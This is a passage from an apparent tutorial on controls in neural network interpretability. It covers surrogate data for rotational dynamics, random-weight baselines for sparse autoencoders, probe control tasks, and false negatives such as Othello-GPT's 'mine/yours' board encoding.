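The two sets have identical covariances across times, units and conditions. In set A, the activity travels clockwise around a circle in all four conditions, so one skew-symmetric matrix fits perfectly (R² = 1). In set B, it travels clockwise in conditions 1 and 3 and anticlockwise in conditions 2 and 4, so the best single matrix is zero and R² is 0. A claim about dynamics is a claim that all conditions follow the same rule, and the three covariance matrices are not enough to tell whether they do.

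Elsayed and Cunningham stress that the analyst has to assume which features are fundamental. Of the three covariances, across times, conditions and units, the one across units is the most debatable because it is already a property of the population. Li points out that the surrogate data for the motor cortex still show some rotation. In a circuit where one group of neurons excites the next and suppresses itself, the rotation produces correlations between neurons, so surrogates that preserve those correlations also preserve part of the rotation. A structure that is no stronger in the real data than in such surrogates may therefore still be one that no single unit shows. A researcher who wants to test only whether tuning and smoothness explain a result would preserve the covariances across times and conditions and let the one across units vary.

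### Is a rotation just a sequence?

The recorded data showed stronger rotations than the surrogates, but this did not settle what the rotations mean. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak activity in a consistent order. They reanalysed the responses of 218 neurons in 108 reaching conditions from the 2012 study. When they sorted the neurons by the time of their average peak, a wave of activity ran through the population, and roughly the same order held in every condition. They then shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron. The paths traced by the principal components stayed curved, so the curvature did not depend on which responses occurred together in a given condition.

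Lebedev and colleagues ran a simulation that had almost nothing in common with motor cortex. Each of 218 artificial neurons had a single bump of activity with a random height in each condition, and each neuron peaked one millisecond after the one before. At first jPCA returned only noise, because by default it subtracts each neuron's average over the conditions, which removes most of a sequence that is the same every time. When they started the sequence 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circles. It did not return circles when all the neurons peaked together, even with different starting times.

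This critique is compatible with Elsayed and Cunningham's result. In set A of the table, unit 2 peaks a quarter of a cycle before unit 1 in every condition, while in set B the order reverses in two of them. A consistent sequence can therefore score higher than surrogates that keep only the three covariance matrices, and a researcher could still find it by noting when each neuron peaks, one neuron at a time, as Lebedev and colleagues did. Their simulation also shows that an identical sequence in every condition isn't enough for jPCA at its default settings, so the timing or strength of the real responses must differ between conditions in a suitable way.

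Researchers disagree about whether the firing sequence itself needs a deeper explanation. Michaels and colleagues simulated tuned neurons that fire in sequence and obtained rotations, but concluded that a dynamical system explains reaching better than tuning does. Lebedev and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar simulation. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* lists rotations studied with jPCA in motor, somatosensory, visual, auditory and prefrontal areas, across monkeys, humans and rodents. Rotations this common are unlikely to be specific to how the motor cortex produces movement.

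Researchers can test the mechanism directly in artificial networks. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent network to hold a simulated arm in place when a force pushed it. The network received the arm's position, velocity and muscle activity with a 50-millisecond delay. They then compared the network's activity with tensor maximum entropy surrogates. They fitted both a skew-symmetric matrix, which allows only rotations, and an unrestricted one.

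| Layer | Rotations only: R² (surrogate median) | Any matrix: R² (surrogate median) |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 0.51 (0.29) | 0.88 (0.48) |
| Output layer | 0.55 (0.27) | 0.83 (0.49) |

All four results were significant. However, activity also rotated in networks trained without any recurrent connections, so rotations that beat the surrogates don't show that a layer's internal connections generate the pattern. Rotations can arise without those connections because the network moves the arm and the arm's movement returns as input, which forms a loop outside the network. In the original network, a linear model predicted the output layer's rotating activity almost perfectly from the sensory feedback alone (R² = 0.99).

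*A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found strong rotations in another recurrent network, this one trained to respond to either colour or motion depending on the context. It concludes, as Lebedev and colleagues did, that the rotations are essentially a by-product of units becoming active in sequence.

Researchers have used the same surrogates to test other statistics. In *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, a recurrent network model fitted neurons' responses to the end of a sound significantly better than it fitted surrogates with the same correlations across times, neurons and stimuli. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* uses surrogates to set a lower bound on how well the activity of two animals should align. Kalidindi and colleagues found the method unreliable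 with fewer than about 30 signals, so they did not apply it to the arm's six muscles. It would also be unsuitable for a group like the six neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B choose a word after "an".

### Choosing a surrogate for a layer

A network that processes each input once has no time axis, so its activation matrix has only two axes, inputs and units. This makes it simpler to choose what to hold fixed, but a bad choice can still make a test meaningless. In a language model, token position could serve as a third axis.

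| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each unit over all inputs | Each unit's set of values | Whether the units are related at all |
| Shuffle each unit within each class | Each unit's values for each class, and so its tuning to the class | Whether a readout relies on how units vary together within a class |
| Draw from a normal distribution with the same covariance | Means, variances and correlations between units | Clusters, curves and other structure beyond correlations |

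Suppose a researcher claims that a layer's activity has a surprisingly low participation ratio, and tests the claim against a surrogate that keeps the covariance matrix between units. The ratio depends only on the eigenvalues of that matrix, so the surrogate has the same ratio as the layer, apart from sampling error. The test would find no difference however unusual the layer's ratio was, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the low dimensionality is unremarkable.

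Shuffling each unit's responses separately gives a usable comparison. The three-unit layer that responds to cats and dogs has a participation ratio of about 1.9. If the same pattern held over thousands of photographs, shuffling would remove the correlations but keep the units' variances of 2, 2 and 1, giving a ratio of 25/9, or about 2.8. The correlations therefore reduce the layer's dimensionality by almost one. However, this control is easy to pass, because units in the same layer receive the same inputs and nearly any layer will have some correlations.

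Shuffling within classes tests more directly whether tuning explains a result. In the same layer, again with thousands of photographs, unit 2 minus unit 3 separates cats from dogs perfectly. If a researcher shuffles each unit's values independently, among the cats and separately among the dogs, both units keep the same averages and spreads for each animal. But unit 3's value no longer comes from the same photograph as unit 2's, so subtracting it can't cancel the effect of the light. Unit 2 has the value 3 for half of the cats and half of the dogs, so no probe can now do better than 75%. The other 25 points came from the way the units vary together, which a table of each unit's tuning to the animal would not have shown.

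Surrogates that keep the covariance are useful for testing claims about shape. The participation ratio can't distinguish points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 from surrogate points drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance. A test based on distance from the centre could, because every point on the circle is 1 from the centre, while about 22% of the surrogate points are within 0.5 of it. An estimate of intrinsic dimension could also distinguish them, since the intrinsic dimension is 1 for the circle and 2 for the surrogate.

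Normal surrogates can also differ from the real activity because they don't preserve each unit's distribution of values. After a ReLU, a unit is never negative and may be zero for most inputs, but a surrogate drawn from a normal distribution will have negative values. A statistic sensitive to this mismatch would differ between the real activity and the surrogates even if the units were independent, so a single-unit property would look like a property of the population. Also comparing the real activity with separately shuffled units helps to expose this error, since shuffling keeps each unit's zeros.

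### When the axes are arbitrary

Shuffling each unit separately assumes that the individual units are meaningful, which is reasonable for the neurons of an MLP but much less so for the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Suppose one unit has a variance of 4 and another is always zero. The participation ratio is 1, and shuffling leaves it at 1, so the activity looks no lower-dimensional than its control. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the activity still lies on the same line, but both units now have a variance of 2 and are perfectly correlated. Shuffling them raises the ratio to 2, so the same activity now looks lower-dimensional than its control.

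Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, distinguish the geometry of activity from its modularity. Geometry, such as the distances between conditions and the number of dimensions, stays the same under any rotation of the axes, while modularity, the sorting of units into groups with similar responses, depends on the axes. A claim about geometry in the residual stream needs a control that also doesn't depend on the axes. Surrogates drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the data meet this requirement because they rotate with the data, but they can't test the participation ratio, which needs a different comparison, such as another set of inputs. A claim that particular units matter needs a control that changes the axes but keeps the geometry, such as a random rotation.

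### Redrawing the weights of a trained network

The surrogates described so far replace a network's activity, so they cannot show whether the network's performance depends on the structure they destroy. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022) instead built surrogate networks and measured how well they performed. The experiment used recurrent networks trained on five tasks from neuroscience, as described by Márton, Zhou and Rajan in *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*.

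Each unit in such a network has weights for the signals it receives and sends, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per kind of weight. Dubreuil and colleagues fitted a single normal (Gaussian) distribution to these points and drew new weights for every unit from it. The new networks had the same overall correlations between input, internal and output weights, but no longer had any division of the units into distinct groups.

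In a simple decision task, which requires adding up a noisy signal over time, the redrawn networks did as well as the originals. They did worse on two of the five tasks, context-dependent decisions and delayed matching. In the first, the network receives two signals and a cue that determines which one to add up. In the second, it has to report whether two stimuli separated by a pause are the same. When Dubreuil and colleagues instead drew the weights from two fitted Gaussians, one for each group of units, the networks could do these tasks again.

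Ostojic and Fusi use a simpler network, with one layer of ReLU-like units, to explain why context-dependent decisions need groups of units. One group is active only in context A and passes signal A to the output, and the other is active only in context B and passes signal B. So the relation between a unit's input weight for signal A and its output weight has to depend on a third weight, the one from the context cue. In a Gaussian distribution, the correlation between two variables is the same whatever the value of a third. A single Gaussian can therefore match every correlation between pairs of weights and still miss the three-way relation the task requires. Similarly, a variable stored as the product of three units' activities can't be detected by looking at pairs of units.

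These groups need not be visible in the units' activity. Ostojic and Fusi describe networks that solve the task after training has changed only the output weights. The input weights remain random, so the units respond to random mixtures of the two signals and don't form groups by selectivity. The groups exist only in how the input weights relate to the output weights. If training also changes the input weights, each unit becomes selective for one of the two signals. Sorting units by their responses to the signals would therefore reveal the groups only in the second kind of network, although the computation depends on them in both.

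A redrawn network can also fail for reasons unrelated to groups. Dubreuil and colleagues found that when training starts from large random weights, the learned changes become correlated with those weights. Redrawing the changes breaks that correlation and can impair a network even on tasks where groups may be irrelevant. The poor performance with one Gaussian is therefore weaker evidence that groups matter than the recovery with two, which specifically restored the groups. For context-dependent decisions, the researchers also tried networks with more internal dimensions and retrained the single fitted Gaussian to perform as well as possible, but it still fell short.

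*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports a related experiment that redrew the weights of image networks layer by layer from Gaussians with the trained network's covariances, rotating each covariance to fit the activity of the layers already redrawn. The widest redrawn network classified 85% of images correctly, or 89% after its final classifier was retrained, compared with 92% for the original. None of its units is a copy of a trained unit, so most of the performance came from the covariances and very little depended on the particular trained units. This description fitted narrower networks less well, apparently because their trained weights were not Gaussian.

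The importance of distinct groups of units depends on the task and the size of the network, and low-dimensional activity doesn't reveal whether such groups exist. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026) discusses circuit models by Pezon and colleagues that can produce low-dimensional population dynamics with single-neuron selectivity anywhere from ordered to completely random.

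## Would the same analysis find the structure in a network that had not learned it?

Surrogate data can show that a result isn't explained by simpler features of the same activity. To show that a network learned the structure, researchers also need to run the same analysis on an untrained network. For example, linear decoders could read a simulated animal's position from image networks with random weights, so training wasn't needed to make position readable.

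Suppose an SAE trained on a language model has a latent that is active for the word "papers". The latent may reflect something the model learned about papers, or it may reflect only the input text, since almost any network passes on some trace of its input. The architecture could contribute too, since nonlinear layers may make activity look sparse whatever their weights are. And with tens of thousands of latents, the SAE may have one that matches the word by chance. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomising the network's weights, its input, or parts of the analysis tool.

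### Randomising a language model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

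| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Redrawn, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Learned |
| Fully redrawn | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random, but the same each time a token appears |
| Step 0 | The random weights from which training started | Random, but the same each time a token appears |
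| Noise input | Learned | A new random vector each time a token appears |

Training changes the size of a network's weights, so a difference between the trained model and step 0 might reflect only weight size. Comparing the trained model with the redrawn versions removes that explanation. On some measures, the redrawn versions were closer to the trained model than step 0 was, and Heap and colleagues suspect that weight size is the reason.

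They scored the latents with a common automated method. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation of what the latent responds to. It then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

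In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained version and the three random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise-input version scored close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activity of the trained and random-weight versions about equally well. In the smallest models, the random-weight versions scored relatively low on interpretability, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models got larger.

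The trained and random-weight models did differ in how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured by entropy. A latent active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was usually lower in the random-weight models and did not rise in the same way, so most of their latents responded to one token or a few.

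Explanations can hide this difference. One latent in a redrawn model had the explanation "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", but in its top examples it responded only to the token "tasks". Someone reading only the explanation would think the latent was much more abstract than it is.

High entropy alone isn't evidence of abstraction, because the noise-input version had the highest entropy and its latents had no good explanations. Entropy and explanation quality are more informative together. In the random-weight versions of the largest model, latents that responded to more varied tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained version also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their explanations.

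### Does the structure come from the data or the architecture?

The noise-input version keeps all the trained weights, yet its latents were almost impossible to explain. Interpretable latents therefore seem to need a consistent vector for each token. The random-weight versions have such vectors, which may be all that an SAE needs to find a latent for "papers".

A layer with arbitrary weights can preserve this kind of structure. In the earlier example of three colours in two units, red had the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a layer adds twice the second unit's value to the first and leaves the second unchanged. The directions become (1, 0), (1.23, 0.87) and (−2.23, −0.87). Each colour still has its own direction, although the layer has learned nothing about colours.

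Heap and colleagues also found signs that the architecture can add structure. They passed word vectors, and random noise with the same mean and variance, through a small ReLU network with random weights. In both cases, an SAE could reconstruct the network's output more sparsely than its input. They leave open whether the architecture or the data matters more in Pythia. The noise-input models were often much harder to reconstruct than the others, which suggests the data matters more, but those models had trained weights. Fully separating the two causes would also require testing random weights with noise input.

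### Measures that do separate trained from random models

In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on one layer of a finished Pythia model with a billion parameters to SAEs trained on the same layer of the step-0 model. As in the experiment by Heap and colleagues, the interpretability scores were close, though slightly higher for the finished model.

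The finished model did much better on sparse probing, which here used latents instead of neurons, and on spurious correlation removal. In the second test, researchers train a probe to predict profession from biased data in which, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then remove the latents most related to gender and measure how much the probe improves on balanced data.

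The random model scored higher than the finished model on one measure, targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight, because the measure depends on changes in probe accuracy, and probes start from a lower accuracy on the random model. A probe on the whole residual stream was 94% accurate for the finished model and 84% for the random one, so much of a 94% score can come from a network that has learned nothing.

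A later audit makes some of these results less useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, checked how much the SAEBench measures vary when repeated on the same SAE, how well they track the truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether they can tell apart stages of an SAE's training. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation failed more than one check at their standard settings, which removes one result in favour of the trained model and the only result against it. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable measure tested, so the sparse probing result is the best evidence of the three.

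*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which predates *SAEBench* and the Pythia experiment, found a clearer difference between trained and random-weight models when it studied language models trained on board games. It tested whether SAE latents correspond to facts about the board, such as which piece is on which square. Coverage measures how well individual latents detect such facts, and reconstruction measures how well the latents recover the whole board. SAEs scored 0.11 for coverage and 0.01 for reconstruction on a chess model with random weights, and 0.27 and 0.08 on an Othello model with random weights. SAEs on the trained models scored far higher.

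Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful concepts are usually rare, which suits an SAE, whereas a useful chess concept may be common. The measures used for language and chess also differ. A latent that responds to a single token can get a high interpretability score, but the board position depends on all the moves so far, so a latent that responds only to the latest move reveals little about it. A test is more likely to separate trained from random networks if it measures something the network has to compute from several tokens.

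SAE researchers have mostly accepted the Pythia results and questioned the scoring. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others as saying that the results are valid but partly explained by the automated scoring. The "dead salmon" is a fish in which a careless brain-scan analysis once found activity. Karvonen and colleagues note that their own scoring is based on which passages activate a latent, not which tokens. That difference probably explains little, because Heap and colleagues tried both methods and found similar overlap. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show anything extra that SAEs may find in trained models.

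### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Randomising the network doesn't show how much of a score comes from the SAE itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They tested three baselines, each of which restricts either the encoder (W_enc in the earlier equations) or the decoder (W_dec):

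- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine each latent's response stay random, while its threshold and the decoder learn.

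Their main comparison, in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, is between the trained SAE and the best baseline on each measure. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the SAE, 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72. The editing test transfers latents from one word to another to change one fact without changing others. For example, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

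No single baseline did this well on everything. The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

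Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks, so even the frozen encoder is well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of latents, since some of the 73,728 random latents will correlate with almost any concept. A probing score of 0.64 is therefore no evidence that the SAE learned when its latents should be active.

The frozen decoder's score of 0.69 is less surprising because probing depends on when latents are active, which this baseline can still learn. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for both probing and interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88.

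The editing result depends heavily on the small amount of learning that the soft-frozen decoder allows. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but freezing the decoder completely lowered it to about 0.56. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve the other facts but fail to change the chosen one.

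Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs also scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing there, so the small gap between them and the baselines is little evidence about either. Across all three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better than a baseline in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore too strong to say, as Korznikov and colleagues do, that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs.

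In five of the six combinations of layer and design, the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline was larger with five latents than with one. Korznikov and colleagues regard even the larger gaps, of about 3% to 8%, as modest, but someone who tested only one latent at a time would have underestimated what the SAE had learned.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activity from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and the right number of active latents, so each SAE could in principle have learned every feature.

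In the more realistic version, some features were active in 6% of data points and others in only a few per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43%.

An SAE can reconstruct so much from so few features because some features are active much more often than others. In this data set, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. An SAE that learns those features and approximates the rest will have a small error, even though it misses more than 90% of the features.

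Rarity doesn't fully explain the missed features, because three of the four designs recovered almost none even when all the features were equally common. Those three still explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to recover them.

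On real activity, frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data, but this doesn't follow, because they also argue that these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK also recovered features best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general.

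### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A probe trained on labelled examples raises a similar problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether an accurate probe shows that a network represents grammar, or only that the probe has learned grammar from its training labels. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags.

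The control task gives each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. If "dog" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, it has that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Shuffling the label of every example separately would be a weaker check, because even a probe that was good at memorising could not predict such labels in new sentences.

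Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe and layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

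The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP can learn random tags nearly as well as parts of speech. Its accuracy therefore gives little reason to think that the layer organises words by part of speech. Reducing the MLP to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrict probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

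The last row combines a control task with a randomised network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word embeddings and passed them through recurrent layers with untrained weights. A probe on the trained second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on this baseline, but it is 10.8 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on the untrained layers relies more on recognising individual words. Training improved accuracy more when the probe had to find which other word each word depends on grammatically, from 79.9% for the untrained layers to 89.7% for the first trained layer.

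### Objections to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, so control accuracy would measure the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running the same control task on a random model. Control accuracy fell substantially for all three kinds of probe, so it depends on the network too. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, control accuracy with the same linear probe also varies by layer, from 65% to 76%. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, and a difference in selectivity between layers may only reflect how easily words can be recognised in each.

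Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising memorisation at all in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, because learning words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has one tag, so the ideal probe is a simple lookup table.

Their more basic objection is that no calculation on a sentence can add information about its grammar. If no two sentences produce the same activation vectors, no information is lost either, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. On this view it makes no sense to prefer a weak probe, because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information present.

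A network with random weights would usually also give different sentences different vectors, so it too would contain all the information. The amount of information therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Training can change how easily a simple readout extracts that information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may be what researchers really want to measure, but say that nobody has defined it well and that counting a probe's layers isn't enough.

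As an alternative to control tasks, they propose control functions, which remove a chosen part of the information from the activity. Theirs replaces each word's vector in context with a fixed vector for the word alone. The gain is

gain = H(tag | word alone) − H(tag | vector in context),

where H is the uncertainty about the tag that remains, in bits. They tested BERT, a Google language model from 2018, in 11 languages, using fastText vectors for the words alone. In English, the total uncertainty about the part of speech is 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total.

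BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the languages. In theory BERT can't do worse, but in Basque it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while fastText left 0.29. This can happen because researchers have to train both probes on limited data, and the BERT probe ended up further from the best possible probe. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, by at most 12%. So a probe can be very accurate on parts of speech mainly because most words have a usual tag.

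Control tasks remain a standard recommendation. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The criticisms suggest a more cautious reading, because high selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe's accuracy comes from memorising words, but the network may still have received the property with its input. A comparison with an untrained network tests that possibility separately.

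### Choosing a control

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 weights | Input text and architecture | Everything training changed, including weight size | Training produced the structure |
| Redrawn weights | Input text, architecture, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights | The structure depends on more than the size of the weights |
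| New random vector for each token | Architecture and trained weights | The identity of the tokens | The structure depends on regularities in the input |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | The network's activity and the SAE's ability to learn thresholds and a decoder | Learned rules for when latents are active | A score depends on what the encoder learned |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | The network's activity and a learned encoder | Learned directions | A score depends on the directions the SAE learned |
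| Synthetic features | The SAE and its training method | Any connection to a real network | The SAE can recover features known to exist |
| Control task | The activity and the identity of each word | The relation between words and their real labels | A probe does more than memorise a label for each word |
| Control function | The identity of each word | Its context | The activity carries information from context |

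The appropriate control depends on the claim. An untrained network can also contain a direction for the word "papers", so finding one there doesn't refute the claim that a trained layer contains it. Claiming that the model learned the direction requires evidence that the trained model differs from a random one, at least in the strength of the structure. Such a difference may not show up in a comparison of average scores, as happened with the interpretability scores for Pythia.

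A network can also use structure that it did not learn. A trained language model's predictions depend on the current token, so removing a direction for "papers" could well harm them, even if the direction would have existed with random weights. Heap and colleagues cite work by Zhong and Andreas in which transformers learned algorithmic tasks although only their embeddings were trained. Those models relied on the layers between input and output, whose weights stayed random.

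## Why can an analysis find nothing when the network has the property?

Controls such as untrained networks and random labels guard against reporting structure that isn't there or that training didn't produce. A researcher can also get a false negative, finding nothing in a network that has the property. For example, a linear probe can't read a parity, and a sparse autoencoder can miss most of a layer's features. False negatives also occur when the researcher describes the variable in the wrong terms, makes a wrong assumption about how the network stores it, discards the relevant direction, looks in the wrong place, or ablates a component whose loss the rest of the network compensates for.

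### The wrong description of the variable

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The lists didn't include the state of the board, but the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

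Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% in the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

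Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by labeling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the error rate of linear probes fell to 0.4% in the best layer, while their own linear probes for black and white stayed at about 25%.

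The original labels failed because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. If we write +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and +1 for odd moves and −1 for even ones, the product is +1 for black and −1 for white, so reading the colour is a parity problem. A linear probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones, which is probably why its error rate was well below the 47% from always guessing "empty".

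The nonlinear probe's success was a sign that the linear probe was missing something, because the nonlinear probe failed on the untrained network and so could not have worked out the board by itself. Another useful test is to train separate linear probes on subsets of the inputs. On odd-numbered moves alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour should have worked.

Each new set of labels gives a probe another chance to succeed by luck. Nanda and colleagues tested their probes on 1,000 new games and then intervened on the network. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream to flip one disc, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Labels that fit only by luck would be very unlikely to pass the intervention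 test. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

### The wrong form of storage

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. The whole sequence has to pass through the network's activation vector at the end of reading, so that vector must contain every token and its position.

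They first guessed that each position had its own subspace. To test this, they used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learned which rotated coordinates belonged to which position. A swap counted as a success only if the network then produced exactly the expected sequence. They also tried giving a subspace to each pair of neighbouring tokens.

| Units in the network | Sequences repeated correctly | Swap, one subspace per token | Swap, one subspace per pair | Edit by scaled directions |
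|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks performed the task well, yet linear swaps almost never worked on them. Csordás and colleagues found a clue to how these networks did the task by plotting the gates of single units. Each unit has a gate that controls how much new input it takes in. In the largest network, the gates of different units shut sharply at different positions. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

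One unit is enough to show how a network can store a sequence this way. If A is +1, B is −1, and the three positions have scales 1, 0.4 and 0.16, then the sequence A, B, B is stored as 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. The largest term determines the sign, and 0.44 is positive, so the first token must be A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second token is B. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also B. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network has to peel off each token to reach the next. It can do this because each token it produces becomes its next input.

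All the positions share the same direction, so no rotation can give each position its own subspace. A linear probe also does badly. In the one-unit example, its best cut-off identifies the second token in only six of the eight possible sequences.

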